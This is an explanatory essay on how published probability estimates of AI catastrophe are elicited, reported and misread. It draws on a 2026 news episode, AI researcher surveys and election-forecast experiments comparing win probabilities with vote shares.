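# Communicating probabilistic AI risk estimates without distorting public response

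## What AI risk estimates say and how responses to them go wrong

AI risk estimates are numbers researchers, company leaders and forecasters publish for how likely artificial intelligence is to cause a catastrophe, or how soon very capable systems will arrive. Most are personal judgements. For years they circulated mainly among people who work on AI or its risks, but in September 2026 one reached a mass audience.

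On 8 September, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at the leading AI companies OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and warned on X that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". He gave no probability. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment science (roughly, getting AI systems to act on human goals and values), replied that Coxon was correct: "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." In a follow-up post, quoted in the Fox Business article *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'*, Hubinger called the risk from present models low. He was worried about superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, arising once AI systems start to improve themselves.

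Two days later Coxon's post, which gave no number, had more than 150 million views, according to Fortune (2026). Hubinger's post, which gave one, had more than 10 million, according to GDN Online, so many of the people who know the number probably got it from the news. Politicians reacted within a day. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *We're living in an AI twilight zone*, list senators from both American parties, including Ted Cruz, who had until then mostly stressed the race with China. In Britain the former minister Darren Jones cited Hubinger's comments in a letter calling for an international treaty on AI, as Gaydio reported. Some of the best-known people in the field had already been giving similar figures for years, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026).

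### The parts of an estimate

To understand exactly what Hubinger claimed, a reader needs to know the outcome, the time window, any conditions, whose belief it is and how that person reached it. Reporters changed or dropped nearly all of these details at some point in the first two days.

The predicted outcome, the death of all humans, was extreme but fairly definite. The CBS News headline, *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*, is vaguer. Read literally, it gives a chance that AI will be *able* to kill everyone, which is a weaker forecast than a chance that it will. Hubinger is partly responsible, since he wrote "could kill all humans" in one sentence of his post and "it is >10%" in the next. The Associated Press story, Huamani (2026), *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*, left out the number and reported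 a belief that AI could "threaten human life".

Writers distorted the time window most. Hubinger's decade runs to September 2036, while Coxon's "end of the decade" falls around 2030, and writers repeatedly confused the two. *10% Chance AI Kills Us by 2030, Warns Jacob Coxon* (Chen, 2026), published on the small site Auton AI News, combines Hubinger's number with Coxon's name and deadline. *Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026), which criticizes the figure, quotes the post correctly but a few lines later restates it as a chance that AI will destroy us by 2030. If the risk were spread evenly over the ten years, 10% by September 2036 would come to a little over 4% by the end of 2030, so the wrong date more than doubles the reported near-term risk. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) repeated "more than 10%" without a time window.

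A conditional estimate gives the probability of an outcome if a stated condition holds, such as no new regulation. Hubinger stated no condition, so his number is most naturally read as already allowing for the chance that governments step in or companies slow down. Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*, added a condition, reporting a 10% chance "without proper safeguards". This makes the forecast milder because, if safeguards help at all, a 10% risk without them implies an overall risk below 10%. The expert survey charted by Scribner (2026) in *Here's how AI could kill us all* does contain a conditional estimate. The experts put the chance of catastrophic harm from dangerous AI capabilities between 2025 and 2030 at 21.5%, assuming that business carries on along its current path. That figure is not directly comparable with Hubinger's,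 because it is conditional and because catastrophic harm is a much lower bar than extinction.

Reports also differed on whose belief this was. Hubinger wrote "personally", and Open Magazine's *‘AI could kill us all’* identified the number as his own and not an official one. The headline of Leong (2026) on the technology site HotHardware, *Anthropic Safety Researcher Quits, Warns AI Could Kill All Humans By 2036*, gives Hubinger's deadline without a probability and attributes the warning to the man who resigned. The title of an essay by the writer Cal Newport, *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, goes further and presents one employee's forecast as a threat by the company.

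Hubinger's post did not explain how he arrived at the number, so news outlets had no method to report. GDN Online noted that he also did not say how AI would wipe people out.

### A number for a belief

Hubinger's figure is a subjective probability, which is a degree of belief expressed as a number. One traditional way to interpret such a number is as betting odds. Someone whose degree of belief is 10% should think it fair to stake one pound to win nine. Airlines' accident rates, by contrast, are frequencies calculated from counts of past flights and crashes.

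Beliefs and frequencies are harder to tell apart in practice than in theory, because a good forecaster's track record can give their beliefs something like a frequency. Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* gives the example of a superforecaster, a person with an unusually strong record of predicting world events, who puts the chance of a ceasefire at 17%. That number is useful because the same person has given 17% to hundreds of other events, and about 17% of them happened. Forecasters call this match between stated confidence and results calibration. Human extinction has no comparable set of past cases, and being well calibrated on elections or wars does not guarantee being well calibrated on extinction.

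Waiting would not settle the question either. Suppose one forecaster gives extinction by 2036 a 10% chance and another gives it 1%. If humanity survives, the first had given that outcome a 90% chance and the second 99%, so the evidence favours the second forecaster by a factor of only 99/90, or 1.1. If extinction happens, no one will be left to compare the forecasts. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, makes the same point about the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock's remedy for vague predictions, which is to define the outcome, set a deadline and wait. As a partial solution, Harford mentions a project involving Tetlock that forecasts smaller AI disasters, starting at a thousand deaths or a billion pounds lost, which people could at least observe. How much can be inferred about extinction from a good record on these smaller disasters is still a judgement call.

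What should a reader make of a number like this? Shendruk calls it "a hunch with a percent sign" and thinks it worthless. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue more narrowly. A forecaster can try to convince a sceptic by induction from past cases, by deduction from a theory, or by subjective judgement. They have no quarrel with AI risk forecasting as an academic exercise and object only to its use in public policy. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, accepts that there is little empirical evidence, but allows that expert judgement may be the best evidence available. These positions are closer together than they sound, since the best available evidence can still be poor. Shendruk is right that nobody measured anything. But "worthless" seems too strong to me as a general verdict on subjective probabilities, 

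because a person who says 10% has told the world that they are neither at one in a thousand nor at one in two, and others can ask why. Some forecasters do publish their reasons. Robins (2026), in *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why*, explains a rise from 3.38% a year earlier, and readers can dispute the explanation point by point. The two decimal places add no accuracy.

### P(doom) and timeline estimates

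People in the field call a number like Hubinger's a p(doom), meaning a person's own probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe. People who use the term differ on what counts as doom and on the timeframe. Scribner notes that some mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society.

Suppose a forecaster gives a 2% chance to AI killing everyone this century, a further 3% to civilisation collapsing with survivors, and a further 10% to people living on under AI systems they can no longer control. The same beliefs give her a p(doom) of 2%, 5% or 15%, depending on which outcomes she counts as doom. This ambiguity also affects real figures. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Axios in 2025 that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly". Shendruk defines p(doom) as the probability of extinction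 and lists Amodei's as 10–25%.

A timeline estimate is a forecast of *when* AI will reach a stated level of capability. It need not involve any harm. Someone can expect superintelligence in three years and be cheerful about it, or expect it in fifty and be terrified. The two kinds of estimate do meet whenever a p(doom) has a deadline. If superintelligence is the only route to extinction that matters, then:

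P(extinction by 2036) = P(superintelligence by 2036) × P(extinction by 2036, if superintelligence arrives by then)

Two forecasters can both estimate a 10% chance that superintelligence will come soon and cause extinction. One might give a 50% chance that it comes soon and a 20% chance of extinction if it does, while the other gives 20% and 50%. They would want quite different policies, but readers who see only "10%" in a headline can't tell which view is behind it.

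### Where distortion enters

Distortion here means that the way an estimate is presented causes a gap between its content and what its audience understands, believes or does. It can affect understanding, belief or behavior, and each needs its own measure.

Comprehension is the easiest to check. A researcher can ask people what outcome the forecaster named, by when and with what probability, and compare their answers with the original estimate. Someone who read Chen's headline and now thinks Coxon gave a 10% chance of extinction by 2030 has misunderstood the estimate, whatever they conclude from it.

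Belief is harder to assess than comprehension, because a reader can understand an estimate and still update too much, too little, or with too much confidence, and there is no agreed correct amount to update on Hubinger's opinion. A researcher can instead show one group the bare number and another group the same number with an account of where it came from. If the second group ends up believing something different, the bare version left out information that mattered to them. There is good reason to expect a difference. Valentine (2026), in *Probability, in public communication, is not just "a report of subjective uncertainty"*, argues that most listeners assume an expert's percentage came from a well-understood procedure, because most percentages they meet, such as rain forecasts and surgery odds, did. He gives the example of a financial adviser who tells a client that their portfolio has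 a 0.05% chance of going bust and later admits to having guessed. The client would be angry even if the guess was sincere. Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, similarly complains that Hubinger's job title leads people to hear an expert estimate, although the field has no record of predicting such events. Both arguments are about how audiences think, but neither author tested them on an audience.

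People's behaviour should be judged against what they would do if they understood the estimate properly and gave it the weight they think it deserves. The size of their reaction is a bad guide. The mathematician Timothy Gowers calculates in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026) that cutting the probability of extinction by 0.1 percentage points would save more than eight million lives in expectation, because that is 0.1% of everyone alive. Someone who accepts anything like Hubinger's figure therefore has grounds for a very large response. Axios compares that figure to Boeing's head of safety announcing a one-in-ten chance that the next generation of aircraft ends in catastrophe. Almost nobody would call passengers irrational for refusing to board after such an announcement.

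An underreaction can be a distorted response. Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* described the figure as slightly less than the New York Jets' playoff odds. The joke conveys the size of the number, but it may also encourage readers to dismiss a 10% risk of everyone dying as they would reasonably dismiss a bad football team's chance of making the playoffs, even though the stakes are far higher.

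The September episode is not enough to determine how much distortion of each kind occurred. The headlines record what was presented to readers, and view counts measure reach, but finding out what people came to believe requires polls and experiments.

### Why election forecasts are a useful comparison

There are still few experiments on AI risk numbers, and election forecasts are probably the closest better-studied case. A particular election happens only once, forecasters publish a probability for it to a mass audience, and researchers can measure whether people then vote. Much like a reader of Hubinger's post, a voter who reads that a candidate has a 10% chance of winning has to work out what a percentage means for something that will happen once or not at all.

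Election forecasts differ greatly from p(doom) estimates, though. Elections recur, so a forecaster can build a model on past ones. They also resolve on a known date, usually with an undisputed winner. Anyone can then score the forecasts by checking whether the favourites a forecaster gave a 70% chance won about 70% of the time. Voters are often right to assume that an election forecast has a method and a track record behind it, but readers who assume the same of a p(doom) are wrong.

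This affects how far the election evidence carries over to AI risk. Findings about comprehension should carry over best, because reading a percentage is much the same task in both cases. Findings about belief carry over less well, since voters have had chances to learn which forecasters to trust. Findings about behaviour carry over least, because voting is a single act on a fixed day and people alarmed about AI have no equivalent occasion to act.

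## How the question and the scale change the number

An estimate can go wrong during elicitation, the process of getting it from a respondent, which includes the wording of the question and the scale on which people answer. Hubinger chose his own wording and volunteered a percentage. Many other AI risk figures come from surveys, whose designers choose the wording and scale for everyone, and those choices can change the estimates enormously. In one extreme case, a new answer scale and a list of examples cut the median estimate of the risk of human extinction by a factor of 750,000.

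### The same sample on two scales

Between June and October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on threats to humanity with 80 experts and 89 superforecasters. Alongside the tournament, it surveyed college graduates, largely from Britain and the United States, as Bridget Williams describes.

The 912 graduates first answered in percentages. Their median estimate for human extinction by 2100 was 5%, compared with 1% for the superforecasters and 6% for the experts. For extinction caused by AI, the medians were 2% for the graduates, 0.38% for the superforecasters and 3% for the experts. The public's estimates seem reasonable here because they fall between those of the two specialist groups.

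The Institute then ran a follow-up with respondents from the same sample. This time they saw the odds of ten reference events, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning in one's lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million), before filling in the X in "1 in X" for each risk. The median answer was 1 in 15 million for extinction by 2100 and 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI. The earlier answer for extinction by 2100 was 5%, or 1 in 20, which is 750,000 times higher.

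The percentage answer makes humanity's extinction this century 15,000 times as likely as a given person's death by lightning, while the odds answer makes it one-fiftieth as likely. *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions* compares the 95th and 5th percentiles of the tournament forecasters' predictions, leaving out zeros, and finds ratios of between 66,500 and 489,000. The change of format shifted the typical graduate's answer by a larger factor, about 750,000.

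The percentage scale may explain why the answers moved so far. Most percentages people see in daily life lie between 1 and 99, so someone who thinks extinction is very unlikely but possible may choose a number that seems low in that range, such as 5%. When asked for odds, the same person may find 1 in 20 alarming and give a much lower probability. The list of examples could also explain the change. After reading about lightning and presidents, the graduates may have thought a normal answer was one in hundreds of thousands or millions. The follow-up changed the scale and added the examples at the same time, so it can't separate these explanations. A better experiment would give some people percentages with the same rare examples (lightning becomes 0.0003%) and others odds with only common examples, such as the roll of a die.

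Examples can also inform people. A graduate who learns how rare death by lightning is may realise that 5% was far more than she meant. That doesn't seem enough to make the second answer the better one, because it implies that extinction by AI is a third as likely as a random newborn becoming president. It is hard to think what a graduate could know about AI that would justify such a precise and reassuring estimate.

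A simpler possibility is that most respondents had no stable belief about the size of the risk and made up an answer to fit the response format. They may still have had a view about how threats compare. AI accounted for two-fifths of the median extinction risk in percentages and half of it in odds, a small change next to the 750,000-fold difference in the median itself. These are ratios of medians, so they are only weak evidence. But if the explanation is right, neither 5% nor 1 in 15 million should go into a headline as what the public believes. The Institute seems to have taken the problem seriously. *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, its plan for work after the tournament, lists better methods of eliciting low probabilities among five research topics.

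### What AI Impacts asked the experts

Probably the best-known survey figure for AI risk, a median of 5%, comes from AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the results of the 2023 survey. The group contacted about 20,000 people who had published at six leading venues, and 2,778 took part, a response rate of 15%. The survey randomly assigned each respondent one of three direct questions about extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". A separate question told people to assume that machines will one day outperform humans at every task, and to divide 100% among five possible long-run effects, from extremely good to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

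| What respondents estimated | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances cause extinction or disempowerment, no deadline | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causes it, no deadline | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances cause it within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| Extremely bad long-run effect, as one of five outcomes | 2,704 | 5% | 9.0% |

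The three direct questions together have 2,637 answers, about 95% of everyone who took part. Readers who notice only the 655 sometimes wrongly conclude that most researchers skipped the subject.

The second question got a median of 10%, compared with 5% for the first, even though it describes a narrower event and should get a lower probability. Losing control of AI is only one way in which AI advances could end humanity. The 2022 wave had the same two medians with much smaller groups. Going by the published means and spreads, chance alone would produce a gap in means as large as the one in 2023 less than 1% of the time. Perhaps naming a mechanism makes the outcome easier to picture. Some respondents may also have read the question as asking how likely extinction is *if* humans can't control AI.

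The five-outcome question had a mean of 9%, well below the others. Its answers should if anything be higher, because "extremely bad" covers more than extinction and the question assumes that very capable machines exist. People probably gave lower numbers because they also had to assign probability to good outcomes. Adding "within the next 100 years" left the median at 5%, which could mean that researchers expect any such disaster to happen within a century, or that they hardly noticed the deadline.

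The experts' answers also varied widely around the median. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, calculates that the middle 90% of answers to the first question ranged from 0% to 70%. Kauk put the same question to 241 language models and got a median of 10%, with the middle 90% between 3.5% and 15.8%. The models' answers plausibly echo human writing, including published expert polls, so someone who asks a chatbot to check the experts' figure may get the same polls back with a narrower spread.

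No newer wave of the survey has replaced these results. AI Impacts ran one in 2024, and Grace (2025), in *FAQ*, promised the findings soon, but Kauk's comparison in November 2026 still relied on the answers from 2023. Other groups have reused the question, with changes that make the results hard to compare. At a public event at Harvard, organisers added the word "unimpeded" in parentheses and had the audience choose from ranges instead of typing a number. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the median answer fell in the 40–60% range, about ten times the researchers' median. Nobody can tell how much of the difference came from the ranges, the extra word, an audience that had chosen to attend an event on AI risk, or the more than two years that had passed since the original survey.

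### Asking for a year or asking for a probability

Grace and colleagues tested how the format of the question affects timeline estimates. They gave half the respondents fixed probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and asked how many years it would take to reach each one. The other half got fixed dates, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, and gave a probability for each.

A consistent forecaster's answers should agree across the two formats. If she says a machine has a 50% chance of existing within 17 years, she should also answer 50% when asked for the probability at 17 years. Yet for machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, the group that named years reached 50% at 17 years, while the group that gave probabilities for fixed dates reached it at 34. Earlier waves of the survey showed the same pattern. Perhaps people who are asked about 50 years take that as a reasonable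 time to wait. Grace and colleagues don't know which format is more accurate, so they fit a curve to each person's three answers and average the curves with equal weight. Their much-quoted forecast of a 50% chance by 2047 therefore combines the answers of two groups, one of which put the 50% point twice as far away as the other.

Asking about occupations instead of tasks had an even larger effect. The combined forecast reached 50% in 2047 for machines able to do all *tasks*, but not until 2116 for machines able to do all *occupations*. An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so the second date should not be 69 years later. The questions also differed in other ways. People asked about tasks were told to assume that science continues without major disruption, while those asked about occupations were not, but first had to think about truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers.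 Considering a surgeon's job in detail may make full automation seem further off. Whatever the cause, these effects are already in the forecast before anyone decides whether to quote its median year or its most likely year.

### Does the framing inflate the risk?

Some AI researchers think the AI Impacts survey leans towards alarm. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, explains that he declined to take part after reading the questions. He objected that many were written from the perspective of people worried about existential risk, and that some required him to assume that machines will surpass humans at everything. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part but regretted it, because the questions included no mechanism by which AI would kill everyone.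 Other critics noted that AI Impacts had funding from effective altruism, a philanthropic movement with a strong interest in AI risk, and that it left out conferences on AI ethics.

Dietterich's point about assumptions is correct, but it doesn't explain the high numbers. The five-outcome question, which made people assume such machines, produced the lowest mean, and the direct questions about extinction contained no such assumption. Given Van Erven's complaint, it is also surprising that the version closest to naming a mechanism got the highest answers.

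A more serious worry is that the respondents may not be representative, because 85% of those invited did not take part. Grace replies that the invitation mentioned only the future of AI progress, that about 95% of those who started the survey finished it, and that most respondents had no special interest in the subject. Her best evidence is that respondents who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5%, which can't be explained by activists taking the survey to push up the numbers.

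The same finding could also mean that 5% is what people write when they mean "unlikely, but not nothing", since people who can barely remember thinking about the subject give the same answer as everyone else. Grace argues that someone whose real guess is 0.0001%, and who feels obliged to enter a whole number, would write 0 or 1, and that it is hard to see how they would get to 5. She adds that researchers who have thought a lot about the subject give similar or somewhat higher numbers, and that to her knowledge the Institute's result with the graduates has appeared only once.

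Her argument works against rounding, but less well against the idea that people choose a position on the scale that *feels* low. The graduates are evidence that people do this, since their median was 5% in one format and 1 in 15 million in another. AI researchers would probably move less, because they are used to numbers and many have views of their own. But even if they moved half as far as the graduates, counting in powers of ten, their 5% would become about 1 in 17,000. All four of AI Impacts' questions used percentages, so agreement among them can't rule out this effect. Asking a random half of the next wave to answer in odds would be an easy way to test for it.

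The more modest claim that many AI researchers do not dismiss the possibility of extinction survives the criticism. It is the claim Grace defends most convincingly, and the survey supports it much better than it supports 5% as a measurement of the risk.

### When a share becomes a chance

Researchers can also ask one question and report the answers as if they had asked another. In June 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute launched the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a regular survey of more than 300 experts. An early question described scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI outcompetes any human software engineer and writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize. The Institute at first announced that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid progress and a 28% chance of slow progress.

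The question was what percentage of LEAP's own panelists would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for what had happened, not how likely each scenario was. One objection in the comments on the Institute's announcement, *Introducing LEAP*, was that "best match" is a weak condition. If AI made less progress than even the slow scenario describes, slow would still be the best match.

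The more basic objection was that a share of people is not a probability, a confusion also common in election headlines. Suppose one expert is certain that progress will not be rapid, but expects 23% of the panel to be enthusiasts who will choose "rapid" regardless. Another sees a 23% chance of a transformation so obvious that every panelist will choose "rapid", and otherwise expects none of them to. If the scoring penalises the square of the error, as LEAP's did, the best answer for both is 23%, even though the first expert's probability of rapid progress is 0% and the second's is 23%.

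The Institute asked the unusual question so that it could score the forecasts. People in 2030 may well disagree about how fast progress has been, but a vote of the panel gives a definite result. That is a fair reason to ask the question, but not to report the answer as a probability, and the Institute corrected both the report and the announcement to say that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. This figure may still be slightly off, because at least one forecaster admitted misreading the question. If others did the same, the 23% is an average of answers to different questions.

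### Windows, conditions and thresholds

Some differences between estimates are just arithmetic. Take a 10% risk over ten years and assume the same risk, *r*, in every year. Humanity has to survive all ten years to survive the decade, so:

(1 − *r*)¹⁰ = 0.90, which gives *r* = 1 − 0.90^(1/10) ≈ 0.0105

A 10% risk over a decade is about 1.05% a year if the annual risk is constant. The annual figure is slightly more than 1% because each year's risk applies only if humanity has survived until then. At the same annual rate, the total risk over a century is 65%.

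At constant rates, Hubinger's estimate implies an annual risk at least twenty times that implied by the survey researchers' median. His "more than 10%" within a decade is over 1% a year, while their 5% within a century is about 0.05% a year. Without the conversion, his figure looks only twice as large as theirs.

A constant annual rate is convenient but not very realistic for AI. Hubinger worries about systems that don't exist yet, so on his view most of the danger comes later in the decade. An annual figure of 1.05% would therefore be too high for next year and too low for some later year. It is useful for comparing estimates with different deadlines, but nobody should publish it as Hubinger's forecast for any particular year.

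Small annual probabilities are also easy to misreport. In 2016 *The Atlantic* corrected a story that had treated an economic modelling assumption, a 0.1% chance of human extinction per year, as a vetted scholarly estimate. The correction gave the figure as ".01", or 1%, which is ten times too high. An annual risk of 0.1% amounts to about 9.5% over a century, while an annual risk of 1% amounts to about 63%.

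With conditions, no formula will do the conversion, and readers have to know what the respondents were assuming. In May and June 2026 LEAP asked about a catastrophe caused by AI in which more than a tenth of the world's population dies within five years. The median expert's answers, from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), depended on the deadline and on how fast AI progresses up to 2030:

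| Assumed progress by 2030 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

All six figures come from the same survey, but the highest is 125 times the lowest, so an editor could choose whichever suited the story. Lowering the threshold for harm makes an even bigger difference. The same experts gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by 2050. An editor could defend either "Experts expect an AI disaster" or "Experts think an AI catastrophe unlikely" as a headline.

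Estimates also depend on assumptions about policy. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts judged 24 kinds of AI risk over the next five years. Assuming business as usual, they gave 18 of them more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome, such as a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. Assuming pragmatic measures to reduce the risks, the number fell to five. Quoting the 18 without the condition leaves out the experts' view that much of the danger is avoidable.

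### Which form looks larger

A writer can make the same risk look bigger or smaller by choosing how to express it. For example, 10% in a decade sounds worse than 1.05% a year. It is less obvious whether percentages or odds sound worse, but many people would probably find 1 in 1,000 more worrying than 0.1%, because the first makes them think of an actual victim and the second seems negligible.

This would fit the graduates' answers. If odds make a given risk feel larger, someone who wants to express "very unlikely" in odds has to give a much smaller number. Odds, which produced the lowest estimates, could therefore also make any given estimate sound most frightening. Converting a survey's percentages into odds for publication might then make readers more alarmed than the respondents were. But the graduates gave estimates rather than reading them, so researchers would have to test this by showing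 different readers the same risk in each form and asking how large it seems.

### What to publish beside the figure

Anyone who publishes a survey estimate should print the full question, including the outcome, the deadline and any assumptions, and describe the answer scale and any examples respondents saw. Readers also need to know when the survey took place, how many people answered that version of the question and how much they disagreed. If other versions gave different results, those should appear next to the headline figure, because they are the best available guide to how much the wording matters.

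A report could give the AI Impacts figure with its question and answer format in a few sentences: "In autumn 2023, 1,321 AI researchers typed in a percentage for the chance that AI advances will ever cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. The median was 5%, and the middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%. Another 661, asked only about such an outcome caused by humans losing control of AI, gave a median of 10%. About 15% of those invited took part in the survey."

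## Chance of winning versus share of the vote

Readers can misunderstand what a percentage measures even when a report gives the full question behind the estimate. Researchers have studied this mistake most closely in elections, because forecasters publish two percentages for the same race. The vote share is the percentage of votes they expect a candidate to receive, and the win probability is the chance that the candidate wins. Both can be correct, but people form different impressions of the race depending on which one they see.

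### Two summaries of one forecast

A forecaster who expects a candidate to get 52% of the vote knows that the result could be somewhat higher or lower. Suppose the possible results follow a bell curve centred on the expected share μ, with standard deviation σ. In a two-way race the candidate wins with more than half the vote, so the win probability is the part of the curve above 50%:

P(win) = 1 − Φ((0.5 − μ)/σ)

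Here Φ(z) is the fraction of a standard bell curve that lies below z. The statistician Andrew Gelman, in *So what about that claim that probabilistic election forecasts depress voter turnout* (2020), uses an expected share of 52% and a standard deviation of 2 points:

P(win) = 1 − Φ((0.50 − 0.52)/0.02) = 1 − Φ(−1) ≈ 0.84

Pollsters usually quote a margin of error of two standard deviations, so they would report this race as 52%, plus or minus 4. Reporters would call it a statistical dead heat. A forecaster using the same numbers would give the leader an 84% chance of winning, which makes the leader sound like a comfortable favourite. Gelman thinks the difficulty is partly mathematical, since even someone who understands probability perfectly has to reconcile the two descriptions.

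The win probability depends heavily on σ:

| Expected vote share | σ = 1 point | σ = 2 points | σ = 4 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 84% | 69% | 60% |
| 52% | 98% | 84% | 69% |
| 55% | over 99.9% | 99% | 89% |

The main argument for publishing win probabilities is that few readers could work out a candidate's chance of winning from a vote share and a margin of error. With a projected vote share two points above the halfway mark, a win is nearly certain if forecasts are accurate to within a point or so, but much less certain if they often miss by four.

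However, a forecaster who underestimates σ will publish a win probability that is much too high. Westwood, Messing and Lelkes (2020), in *Projecting Confidence*, cite evidence that the total error of polls is often about twice the sampling error pollsters report. Doubling σ in Gelman's example cuts the win probability from 84% to 69% without changing the expected share. Westwood and colleagues think underestimating σ explains why so many forecasters gave Hillary Clinton more than a 90% chance of winning in 2016.

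### What readers did with each number

In their first study, Westwood and colleagues showed 4,151 members of a Pew Research Center survey panel a forecast for an imaginary US Senate race. Candidate A shared most of the respondent's views and was better qualified than candidate B. The researchers randomly chose 1,631 people to see A's expected vote share, 875 to see A's win probability, and 1,645 to see both. The expected share varied between 45% and 55%, and the matching win probability between 13% and 87%. Half of those who saw a vote share also saw a margin of error of 2 points. All respondents then estimated A's vote share and chance of winning, and rated how certain they were about who would win.

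People who saw only the win probability were more certain of the outcome than people who saw only the vote share, by 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. The effect was stronger when A was ahead. They also imagined a much less close race. The largest lead in the experiment gave these average answers:

| Forecast shown | Estimated vote share | Estimated chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| 55% of the vote | 56.5% | 59.6% |
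| 87% chance of winning | 64.6% | 69.9% |

People shown an 87% chance of winning took a 55–45 race to be more like 65–35. Their guess would be reasonable only if the forecast error had a standard deviation (σ) of about 13 points, which would make the polls almost useless.

Some respondents mistook the win probability for the vote share. Of those who saw only the win probability, 8.6% gave a vote share within one point of it, which is the source of the often-quoted "one in ten". Hardly any of these matches can be accidental, because only 0.6% of the people who saw just the vote share gave an answer that close to the equivalent win probability. But this mistake accounts for only part of the exaggeration. If 8.6% of the group had answered 87% and everyone else had answered like the vote-share group, the average would have been about 59%, not 64.6%. Most of the effect must come from people who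 knew the two numbers were different but still overestimated the lead.

The two displays were not strictly equivalent. An 87% chance of winning for a candidate expected to get 55% of the vote implies a standard deviation of more than 4 points, while a margin of error of 2 points implies one of about 1 point. Someone who took "55%, plus or minus 2" literally should have thought candidate A was almost certain to win. In practice this hardly matters, because respondents ignored the margin of error, and their judgements were the same whether or not it was shown.

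Nate Silver, who founded the forecasting site FiveThirtyEight, objected that the experiment found people underconfident, not overconfident. Gelman replied that he could see no evidence for this, but the published paper contains some. People who read that candidate A had an 87% chance of winning put it at 70% on average, and those who saw the vote share were further off, at 60%. Silver is right that a win probability gave people a better idea of the chance of winning, though it gave them a worse idea of the vote share. The political scientist Matt Grossmann suggested that this reconciles the two sides, since people are bad at converting either number into the other.

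Thirty-eight percent of respondents gave the same number for the vote share and the chance of winning, which suggests that many treated the two questions as one rather than correcting the forecast. Moving from 87% towards 50% could still be sensible, because forecasters understate their errors and a lot can happen before election day.

### Errors in both directions

Urminsky, Shen and Nero (2018), in *High Chances and Close Margins*, asked people what a forecaster had predicted instead of what they themselves believed, which kept sensible distrust of the forecast from affecting the answers. Between August and November 2016, they showed 1,244 Americans one of FiveThirtyEight's two current forecasts for Clinton and asked them to estimate the other. Those who saw her chance of winning, 75% on average, guessed that her forecast vote share was 60.6%, when it was 52.5%. Those who saw her forecast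 vote share guessed that her forecast chance of winning was 59%, when it was 74%.

The same thing happened with basketball. People who saw a team's chance of winning overestimated the forecast points gap in all four games that Urminsky and colleagues used, and people who saw the points gap underestimated the chance in three of them. The exception was a game with a 54% favourite, where there was little room to underestimate the chance. In another experiment, participants could bet up to $5. When the favourite had a 91% chance, or a 14-point expected lead, people who saw the chance bet $2.39 more on the favourite than on the underdog, compared with $1.62 more for people who saw the points. In a close game, the format made no significant difference.

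A commenter on Gelman's post correctly objected that readers can't work out the chance of winning from an expected vote share alone, because they also need the standard deviation (σ). Urminsky replied that the team had run another experiment, which gave participants enough information to calculate either number from the other. It described a jar of 99 red and green marbles, in which every possible number of red ones was equally likely. A statistician drew 20 marbles, putting each one back before drawing the next, and used the result to calculate the chance that most of the marbles in the jar were red and the expected surplus of red over green. With 14 red draws, for example, the chance was 96% and the expected surplus was 36. The researchers paid participants for accuracy, but participants still overestimated the surplus when they saw the chance and underestimated the chance when they saw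 the surplus.

Urminsky and colleagues leave open whether people reason consistently from a wrong idea of how much results vary or use different rules of thumb for each format. The election averages fit the first explanation fairly well. FiveThirtyEight's two forecasts imply a standard deviation of about 4 points, ignoring the Electoral College. The participants' guesses imply about 15 points for those who saw the chance and 12 for those who saw the share, so both groups answered roughly as if election results varied three or four times as much as the forecaster thought. But these figures are calculated from group averages, and a mixture of people using different rules of thumb could produce the same ones. The marble experiment cannot show which explanation is right, because people who have the information needed for a calculation may still be unable to do it in their heads.

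The two teams agree that a lead looks bigger when expressed as a chance of winning than as the equivalent vote share. Westwood and colleagues blame the win probability, while Urminsky argues that vote shares mislead people just as systematically in the other direction, by making a likely win look like a toss-up. Urminsky also thinks the distortion is small in close elections, where it could matter most. Gelman doubts this, since an expected 60% of the vote for Clinton would have been a landslide on the scale of Ronald Reagan's in 1984. The teams also disagree about whether win probabilities keep people from voting, but that question depends on different evidence.

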